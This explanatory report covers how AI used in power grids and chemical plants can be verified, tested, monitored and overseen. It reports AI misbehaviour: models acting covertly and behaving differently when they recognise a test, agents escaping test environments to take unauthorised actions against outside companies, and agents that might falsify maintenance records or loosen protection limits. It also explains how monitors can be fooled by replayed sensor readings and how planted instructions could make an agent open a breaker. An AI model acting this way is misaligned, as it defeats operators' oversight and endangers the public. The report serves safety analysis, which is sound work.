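Some researchers want to apply proof to far more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) notes that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argues that AI systems with as much potential for harm should meet standards at least as strict. The developer of a system above some threshold of risk or capability would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety.

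The evidence would rest on a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. For load shedding, the model would describe the grid and the uncertainty about it. The specification might require a less than 1% chance of the frequency falling below 48.5 Hz in any emergency. The verifier would produce a proof that an assessor could check without trusting the developer.

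One objection is that nobody can write an adequate model for many of the jobs people want AI to do. Physicists understand power flow well, but verifying a language model that advises control-room staff would also require a model of how tired people respond to advice. A second objection is that someone has to decide, when writing the specification, how much risk is acceptable and which customers bear it. Supporters can fairly reply that testing also depends on a model and a requirement, often hidden inside a simulator, and that written assumptions are easier to challenge. But the guarantee still holds only if the model and specification are adequate, and a regulator who heard only the word "guaranteed" could easily miss that.

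The calculation may also be too hard. Ammann (2026), who directs the research programme that pursues this approach, concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She prefers a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For stability, it can be a quantity that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If it always falls, the system must settle down. Developers can train a neural network to represent such a quantity and have a verifier check it. The drone benchmark works this way, but its network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and a national grid is far more complex.

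### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to have been the largest public test of these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine research teams working on the applications.

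ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, his successor, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

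The second change matters more for infrastructure. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled the second phase of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call for teams to build security-critical software, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million and a cut-off on 31 October 2026.

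This work could still help infrastructure operators. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that now connect parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American defence programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a firewall is conventional software with a specification. A firewall proven to block forbidden traffic protects the load-shedding network from intruders, but the proof doesn't show whether the network will disconnect the right customers.

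ARIA's programme page lists no results from a power, water or transport system. The application it features is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and begun working with industrial partners. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change does not show that proofs for physical infrastructure are impossible. But the programme best placed to attempt such a proof on a real grid now has a different priority.

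## Testing general-purpose models and agents

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so nearly all the evidence comes from tests. The transmission company is considering using one to assist its control-room staff, and needs to know how often it would give bad advice about the company's grid. Most published scores give only the share of tasks a model completed, and those tasks were not the company's own.

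### How an evaluation works

Testers first assemble a task set. For the assistant, each task might be a simulated disturbance, with the alarms in the order staff would see them. A test harness, the software around the model, presents each task, carries out the model's commands and records the result.

The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on cases in which the standard calculation of a grid's power flows finds no solution, because the grid lacks the reactive power that supports its voltage. They had to adjust generators, transformers and other equipment until the calculation worked. On a grid with 89 buses, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% of the 46 cases when it had to list all its changes in advance, and all of them when it could try changes in a simulator. One of its tools tested up to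 a dozen possible changes and ranked them, so the 100% score reflects both the model and its tools. A single copy of DeepSeek V3.2 using the tools solved 63.0% of the cases, but three copies dividing the work solved only 15.2%, probably because the model often failed to submit its decisions in the required format.

Scoring is easiest when the answer can be checked by calculating the physics. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a power grid, some tools and a limited number of checks, then uses a hidden program to recalculate the physics instead of relying on the agent's report. No such program exists for advice to staff, so an experienced engineer has to read the advice and decide whether following it would have made things worse, and two engineers may disagree.

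Testers also need to repeat each task, because a language model's answers vary. The assistant might give good advice on 95% of its runs. If its errors fall at random across disturbances, the company can run it three times, take the majority answer and cut the error rate to about 0.7%. If it errs every time on the same 5% of disturbances, running it again doesn't help. Testers who run each task only once cannot tell which kind of error they are seeing. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model, setup and case only once so that they could cover more combinations with their budget of about $978.

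The last step is to infer from the score how the system will behave in use. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes agents that correct violations of grid limits on standard test networks, and calls the system suitable for critical infrastructure because it tries actions in a sandbox and can undo them. But the sandbox may not match the real grid, and an action may cut off customers' power before anyone undoes it.

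A demonstration is weaker evidence still. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model advised on the start-up of a laboratory loop that imitates a reactor's heat flows. It quoted the readings correctly, suggested changes in 5% steps and flagged impossible sensor values. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but one start-up is not enough to estimate an error rate.

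### Restoring power after a fault

A good average can hide rare, severe failures. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small open models on restoring supply after faults on simulated local networks. The main comparison used 800 cases, each under five conditions ranging from complete information to sparse, unreliable reports. The score, called regret, is 0 when the agent does as well as the best plan found and 1 when it does no better than taking no action.

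Every model had a median regret of zero, meaning it matched the best plan in at least half its episodes. The best model had a mean regret of 0.082, but in the worst 5% of its episodes, regret was at least 0.814, almost as bad as leaving the customers without power. Someone who saw only the mean might wrongly picture a slightly slow restoration each time. For two of the other models, the worst 5% of episodes were no better than taking no action.

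Conventional methods did better than the language models when the reports were noisy. The best language model had a mean regret of 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of existing restoration software and 0.060 for a simple rule that takes the best immediate step. The models are small and some date from 2024, so newer ones might close this gap.

A separate safety check blocked 15,706 of the agents' actions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed them and found that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The check prevented any unsafe action from taking effect, but it had access to the true state of the simulated grid. A real control room has only measurements, some of which may be wrong.

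The results also depended on the instructions. When the researchers removed the explanation of the procedure, the smallest model's regret rose by 0.668, while another model's fell by 0.049. An operator who rewrites the instructions after acceptance testing may therefore change the system's error rate, even if the supplier has not changed the model.

Results from one grid may not carry over to a larger one either. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent's repair rate fell from 61.5% on a 14-bus network to 46.2% on a 30-bus network and 23.1% on a 57-bus network, as repairs needed more steps than the agent was allowed. The perfect scores in *RestoreBench* came from a larger grid but a different task, so neither result predicts performance on a national grid with thousands of buses.

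### Keeping a chemical plant running

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports a much better result. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, had language models supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant long used as a research test bed. The models could change operating targets within limits, switch on ready-made protective controls, follow approved procedures or shut the plant down, but they could not move valves. A program checked each action before it was carried out.

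The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. Basic controls kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all 39. Across four model configurations, three of 156 episodes ended in a trip, an automatic emergency shutdown.

The comparison with basic control makes the models look better than they are, because Alhazmi had disabled two of the plant's more advanced controls. With those switched on, conventional control also succeeded in all 39 episodes. So did a fixed table of rules that had the same information and options as the model. In the dangerous scenarios, switching the disabled controls back on could save the plant.

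The language model's advantage was in diagnosis. Sonnet 5 named the true cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, compared with two for the rule table. But an episode counted as correct if the model named the cause on any of up to 12 calls. A model with a 40% chance of being right on each of five independent calls would be right at least once in 92% of episodes. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the first diagnosis is right, which staff need to know if they act on it.

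The models also tended to intervene when they should have waited, acting in 42 of the 60 episodes in which the plant needed no help. Only one of these interventions caused a trip, so they were mostly harmless in this plant. Unneeded interventions would be more worrying in load shedding, where each one cuts off customers.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares ways of checking an agent's actions before they take effect. It uses a simulated acetone plant that stops in 18 of 20 fault scenarios if no agent intervenes. The table gives the number of stops for two of the four small models tested.

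| Check on the agent's actions | GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | Llama 3.2 3B, deciding when new alarms or faults appear |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond whether the command can run | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Another call to a language model, acting as judge | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Fixed rules about evidence, authority and limits | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Both models did worse with a language-model judge than with no judge, and better with fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and they claim no statistical reliability. They also stopped the simulated clock while the agent was processing, but a real plant would keep running.

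An operator might instead keep its existing diagnostic software and have a language model interpret the output for staff. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this arrangement with seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The models were right 64.67% of the time on their own and 77.43% when they also saw a specialist program's diagnosis, compared with 83.33% for the specialist program alone.

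The language models were more accurate with the specialist tool's advice than without it, but less accurate than the tool alone. When a model was wrong on its own and the tool was right, the model still answered wrongly after seeing the advice in 140 of 295 cases. Models less often abandoned a correct answer for the tool's mistake, doing so in 15 of 99 cases. Instructing the models to weigh both sources did not improve accuracy. Kim repeated each unaided question to separate the effect of the advice from ordinary variation in the answers.

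Kim deliberately chose a specialist program that made enough mistakes to study, so the size of the loss may differ with other tools. But the experiment shows that the transmission company should compare the assistant with the tool alone. If a supplier reports only that its assistant beats a language model without tools, the company cannot tell whether its staff would do better to read the tool's output themselves.

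### From a score to a failure rate

Even if the cases are a fair sample of real use, the formula for failure-free tests shows only that 46 successes out of 46 imply a failure rate below about 6%, at 95% confidence. For Alhazmi's 39 successes, the limit is about 7%. If the three noisy versions of each scenario always have the same outcome, those 39 successes amount to only 13 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 21%.

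Critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to a filing from Princeton cited in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Demonstrating 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. Computers can run that many simulations, but if an engineer has to judge each piece of advice, testing becomes impractical well before 300,000 runs.

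Running a benchmark more times would not make it match the company's operational profile, because benchmark designers choose cases to distinguish between systems. In Alhazmi's test, for instance, 15 of the 39 episodes were included because basic control fails in them.

The definition of success also matters. *RestoreBench* can count a case as solved while some voltages remain outside their normal range, though it reports these violations separately. It also allows up to 40 minutes per case, but staff dealing with an overheating line may have only a few. An average over tasks usually gives a misspelt substation name the same weight as an instruction to open the wrong breaker.

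The transmission company could build a test better suited to its own purpose. The company would use disturbances from its own grid, run the assistant in real time and count a failure whenever the advice would have led competent staff to do harm. The test would mainly take up engineers' time, because they would have to judge the advice again after every update.

### When the tests become too easy

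General measures show AI capability rising quickly. METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2025, METR found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its later estimates show faster growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also shows faster progress since 2024. Both are useful for following trends, but a 50% success rate is far below what any safety function needs, and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

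These measures are now running out of hard enough tasks. METR regards its estimates above about 16 hours as unreliable, since only five of its 228 tasks are that long. It obtained three conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI audited two widely used sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found flawed items in both. If a test rejects correct answers, a better model may not get a better score.

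The infrastructure benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Five of the seven models in *RestoreBench* solved every case on the 89-bus grid when they had tools. In Alhazmi's experiment, a model costing $0.07 per episode had the same perfect record as one costing $2.32. A company choosing between those models learns almost nothing from these results about which would be safer in a harder emergency.

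Testers can write harder tasks, but someone has to work out the right answers and check that the scoring accepts every good solution. Few people can do that reliably for a rare grid emergency. Verification lags here mainly because experts have too little time, and it will keep falling behind as long as models improve faster than experts can write new tasks.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of test runs before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and doing so made them less likely to act covertly.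 Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

This weakens some inferences more than others. If the assistant cannot tell two alarms apart, it will probably confuse them in a test too. The larger concern is behaviour that the model can vary, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions or reports that it skipped a check. Running more tests that the model can recognise as tests does not solve this problem.

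The company can make tests harder for the assistant to recognize by using real alarm records, which contain gaps in the readings and irrelevant messages that simulations tend to leave out. It can also try the assistant on live alarms in a shadow deployment. But an agent that isn't connected to the breakers may notice that its commands have no effect, and connecting it would make the test unsafe.

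### Tests that reached real systems

The agents that escaped their test environments and compromised several companies in 2026 were not isolated cases. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 unauthorised actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half affected outside parties, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. The author, who co-founded a security company that sells protection against such incidents, believes the true number is above 80. Nobody has published the total number of test runs, so the incident rate cannot be calculated from these counts.

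Some of the incidents began with ordinary human mistakes. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take actions it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real.

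These developers have more money and more experience with agents than almost any infrastructure operator. If they can lose control of a test, so could a water company that tries an agent on a copy of its control network. The copy might share a password with the real network or keep a supplier's remote-maintenance link. Safe testing requires people who know the plant's equipment well enough to find such connections and people who know agents well enough to anticipate how one might use them. This combination of skills is scarce, and an operator needs it before running its first test.

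### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or test agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now requires in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

According to the National Law Review, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or human oversight set by the organisation running it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies' examples include moving physical actuators without authorisation, so the definition could cover an agent that opens a breaker without being told to.

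The practices fall into five stages. The right-hand column shows how they apply when the transmission company tests an agent on a copy of its control room.

| Stage | What the agencies recommend | In the company's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give the agent only the access its task needs, expect it to find configuration errors, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk | Disconnect the copy from real breakers and from suppliers' remote links |
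| Detect | Monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep the agent away from monitors and logs | Place a dummy breaker outside the permitted area, with an alarm if the agent touches it |
| Respond | Stop the affected run automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence | Keep the model version, the logs and every rejected command |
| Recover | Rebuild from a verified copy and check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the agent's commands against the new controls |
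| Report | Notify affected parties, meet legal duties and share lessons with the agencies | Tell any supplier or other operator whose systems the agent reached |

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them before use, but don't want AI attackers used where their actions could harm critical systems. The agencies recommend independent outside auditors as well, who would have to come from the same small pool of people.

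The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it says its practices may also apply to those that deploy them. TechRadar objects that it offers little to victims of someone else's test, which is the position an infrastructure operator is most likely to be in. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. An operator that relies on the developer to notify it could therefore go months without knowing that an agent had been inside its network, so it needs to be able to detect one from its own logs.

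The definition of a control incident also leaves out two dangers that matter to operators. If an attacker plants instructions that lead an agent to open a breaker, the agencies treat the action as instructed. And if the control-room assistant recommends the wrong breaker and staff open it, causing a blackout, the assistant has still stayed within its role.

NIST is considering separate guidance for the second kind of failure. At a workshop in May 2026, it proposed work on AI misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that this work could become a second part of NIST's main incident-response guide. Workshop participants warned that agents might fail faster than people could respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also expected investigations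 to be difficult, because an AI system may not repeat a mistake when investigators recreate the conditions.

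## Protection systems, monitors and human operators around the AI

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that no software has to be extremely reliable. For AI, this means letting a simpler system, which engineers can assess separately, limit what the AI can do. The transmission company would then need less evidence about its neural network, because the simpler system would block most of the network's bad commands before they reached the breakers.

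### The simplex architecture

One such design is the simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the equipment but has not been shown to be safe, a simple safe controller on standby, and a safety monitor that switches control between them. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, explains that the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the high-performance one.

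In load shedding, the neural network would be the high-performance controller and the conventional relays would be the safe one. The monitor has to hand over control while the relays can still save the grid. Suppose generators start to disconnect at 47.5 Hz, and the relays need 0.2 seconds to open the breakers. The relays must then act before the frequency drops below 47.7 Hz if it is falling by 1 Hz a second, or below 47.9 Hz if it is falling by 2 Hz a second. Control engineers use the term "recoverable region" for the set of conditions from which the safe controller can still recover.

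The switching rule can be no better than the company's knowledge of that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that rules worked out in advance take little computing time but become conservative when the underlying mathematics is restrictive. An overly cautious rule switches to the relays in nearly every disturbance, so the company gains little from its network, while an overly generous one switches too late.

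In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, Damare and Roy (2022) tried the design on a microgrid (a small local power grid) controlled by a neural network. They proved that the backup controller was safe and derived the switching rule automatically from the proof. In an industry-standard simulator, the design kept the microgrid safe even under attacks on the neural network. This is encouraging for the transmission company, but its grid is far larger and harder to model.

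The backup doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks made while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. These checks must be correct and fast enough to work in an emergency.

The monitor and relays also need protection from the network's software. Nesti and colleagues run the AI and the safety functions on one chip but in separate compartments, so a crash or cyberattack on the AI's side should not spread. If the AI's output arrives late, the monitor can switch to the safe controller. This fallback worked in their tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

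### A separate protection layer

Chemical plants and refineries usually have safety instrumented systems, which protect the plant whichever controller is running it. IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, covers these systems. Each has sensors, a logic unit and a device it can operate, such as a valve. If the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, for example, the system closes the feed valve, whatever the controller is doing.

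The company could add a layer that blocks the network's commands unless separate sensors confirm that the frequency is low. Suppose the network issues two dangerous commands a year, such as an order to disconnect a city when the grid is healthy, and the layer has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. If the two fail independently, the company should expect 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 hazardous events a year, or one every 500 years.

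But some faults could affect both. If a faulty clock corrupts every frequency measurement, the network may order a needless disconnection and the layer may let it through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If c is the share of dangerous commands whose cause also defeats the layer, the number of hazardous events a year is

2 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.001)

| Share of dangerous commands with a common cause | Hazardous events a year | In everyday terms |
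|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | one in 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | one in 250 years |
| 1% | 0.022 | one in 45 years |
| 5% | 0.102 | one in 10 years |
| 10% | 0.202 | one in 5 years |

A common-cause share of 5% makes hazardous events about 51 times as frequent. A layer with a probability of failure on demand ten times lower would barely help, since it would reduce the rate only from 0.102 to 0.100. The company would do better to find out what the network and the layer have in common, such as a power supply, a communications link, a maintenance team or a mistaken belief about how the grid behaves.

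Installing two copies of the same protection helps less than it would if the copies failed independently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared weaknesses. Suppose each of two identical relays has a 0.01 probability of failing when it is needed. If they failed independently, both would fail in one emergency in 10,000. If 5% of each relay's failures affect both, both would fail in about six in 10,000.

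The company cannot learn the common-cause share from experience. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 dangerous commands without a joint failure, which would take 1,500 years at two a year. It therefore has to rely mainly on an engineering argument that the two systems are separate.

### Monitors for limits, unfamiliar inputs and drift

The simplest runtime monitor checks a limit, for example by rejecting any order to disconnect more than 1.2 GW. Others look for inputs unlike the training data, or for drift, where the model gradually becomes less accurate as the grid changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several timescales because conditions may change suddenly, as when a warehouse robot loses its lighting, or slowly, as when plants grow around a farm robot.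 A transmission company would have to detect both sudden sensor failures and the gradual changes caused by a year of new solar farms.

To measure how well such monitors might work on industrial data, Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. He altered the recordings to imitate cyberattacks and set each detector's threshold so that at most 0.1% of normal readings would raise an alarm. With a reading every 30 seconds, that allows about three false alarms a day.

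The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged, for attacks at the second of four severity levels. The classical detectors are mostly long-established statistical methods.

| Attack | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
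| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A company that had tested a neural detector only on the simulator could have badly overestimated its performance. Blakely calculates detection rates by reading, so a detector that flags 10% of readings may still notice a long attack, but load shedding leaves no time to wait. A plain limit alarm raised no false alarms but missed most attacks, with a median detection rate of zero at the three lower levels of severity and 11% at the highest.

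Even the good detectors missed some faults. One that looks for sudden changes ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a working one, because a working sensor always shows some noise. Detectors that compare a sensor's reading with its normal level caught the frozen sensor easily. It is therefore worth using several monitors if they measure different things.

Blakely's results do not establish that classical detectors are better for a grid. The sodium loop was in a steady state for 96.4% of the periods he classified, and he expects learned detectors to do relatively better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes over. A grid is not in a steady state during an emergency. One of the two plants was simulated, but they also differ in other ways, so he cannot say what caused the drop in detection.

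False alarms are a bigger problem in some research on monitors for learned controllers. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best detector raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps when its threshold was set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. At one step every 30 seconds, it would raise about 370 false alarms a day. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against choosing a detector by the usual score, which averages over all thresholds, because a detector in service has only one. The operator has to decide whether fewer false alarms or a quicker response matters more.

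Three false alarms a day may still be too many. If truly unfamiliar conditions arise ten times a year and the monitor catches them all, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real, and staff will learn to ignore them. The company could instead have each alarm hand control to the relays automatically. This would make almost no difference on a normal day, because the relays do nothing while the frequency is normal. But severe disturbances are also unusual, so the monitor may well take control from the network in the emergencies the company bought the network to handle.

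### Where the design fails

Simplex requires a safe fallback. The company cannot simply switch off the grid, so its fallback is a cruder way of running it. That fallback can go out of date. If a block of customers has enough solar panels to export power at midday, relays that disconnect it then will make a power shortage worse. The company has to keep testing the relays against the current grid, even if the network handles every disturbance for years.

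The handover itself can do harm. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. If the network has just disconnected 300 MW of load and the relays then disconnect a full block as well, the frequency may rise too far.

A monitor that checks one command at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps for a town's reservoir and may lower the water level by up to 5 cm an hour. After two days of permitted commands, the level could be 2.4 metres lower, leaving too little water to fight a large fire. The monitor would need a limit on the total change in level as well as on the hourly change. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a similar gap in vehicle safety filters, which mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and not whether the vehicle can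 still finish its journey on its remaining budget.

If a monitor uses the same sensors as the AI, an attacker who tampers with the readings can mislead both. None of Blakely's detectors flagged the replayed readings, which are genuine records of an earlier, healthy period. A network that received them would also treat the grid as healthy. A sensor with its own connection to the protection layer could reveal that the readings don't match the grid's current state, unless the attacker had reached that sensor too.

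Agents are harder to contain because they may have many ways to affect the plant. An agent with a login to the company's maintenance software could mark a relay as tested when nobody had tested it, or raise the limit at which the protection layer acts, without sending any commands to a breaker. The company can limit the agent's permissions and deny it access to the protection settings. But each permission the company adds to make the agent more useful gives the assessor another route to examine.

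### Control-room staff as a safety component

In the advice stage, staff are part of the protection layer. An assessor should ask how often staff miss bad advice, just as one would ask how often a relay fails.

The first limit is time, since nobody can check a command in the seconds after a sudden loss of generation. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. People can still set limits on the AI beforehand and review its actions afterwards.

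Where staff do have time, good advice can help them. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, about half of them with an AI system that suggested what to do. Those with the system reacted and recovered faster, followed procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on questionnaires about how well they understood the situation, and their overall performance was worse. They also spent more time looking at the suggestions and less at the written procedures. When many alarms sounded at once, they found it hard to recover the plant. The paper's summary reports better awareness of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with its own comparison of the two groups.

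Bad advice can do much more damage. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people averaged 87.1% accuracy when an AI system gave them correct advice instantly. When the instant advice was wrong and the workload was high, their accuracy fell to 50.2%. In simulated teams of eight, accuracy was 99.0% with correct advice but only about 74% with wrong advice, because the advice misled people in the same way. This is another common-cause failure, so a second control room operator reading the same screen may add little protection.

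Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, according to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

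If control-room staff caught wrong AI advice as often as the most experienced radiologists did, they would stop slightly less than half of it, far too little for even SIL 1. The comparison is only illustrative, because the radiologists were doing a different job and their AI was wrong far more often than a product on sale should be.

Other medical experiments have found effects of different sizes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found a much smaller loss from wrong AI feedback, which lowered accuracy by 4.8% overall and 9.6%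 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4%. An operator therefore can't take a failure rate for its own staff from this literature.

Students are also imperfect substitutes for control-room staff. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. That second step is expensive, but an infrastructure operator needs a similar check before relying on results from students.

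Loss of practice is even harder to measure. If the network handles every disturbance for five years, the staff who have to take over when it fails may never have managed one. Researchers study the return to manual control in simulators. For example, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. An experiment on students cannot show how much skill experienced staff lose over years.

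The company could measure how often its own staff catch wrong recommendations by including some in simulator drills without warning. If staff caught 29 out of 29, the company could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The drills would need realistic workloads and few wrong recommendations, since people who expect a trick check more carefully than they do on an ordinary night shift.

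### The December 2025 guidance

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends both technical fallbacks and human oversight. It has four principles.

| Principle | What the agencies want operators to do |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear, and keep up their manual skills |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the OT network |
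| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, test on separate equipment before live use, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | List the AI components and everything that relies on them, log their inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass or replace them when they fail |

NSA (2025) summarizes the document as six main measures, all voluntary, including human involvement in critical decisions and adopting AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

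The principles are sound, and the rule that data can only flow outwards is particularly useful. It means a faulty or hijacked AI system has no direct route back to the equipment, and an engineer can check that without understanding the model. The rule suits forecasting and maintenance, but automatic load shedding needs a path to the breakers, so the company would have to break the rule for it.

The guidance gives operators less help in deciding how much protection is enough. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The agencies do tell operators to learn how often an AI system raises false alarms and misses real events, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. An operator that follows this advice should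 collect the same figures for the staff who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

### How much work the design saves

Suppose the company will accept one hazardous event in 100 years. Without a protection layer, the network may issue no more than one dangerous command in 100 years, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 300 years of operation with no dangerous commands. With a fully independent layer whose probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001, the network may issue up to ten dangerous commands a year. The company could show that with the same confidence in less than four months of shadow deployment, as long as those months were typical and no dangerous command occurred.

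The saving shrinks quickly if the two systems share causes of failure. With a common-cause share of 1%, the trial would take just over three years, and with 5%, 15 years. So the company should put much of the effort it saves on testing the network into showing that the layer is separate.

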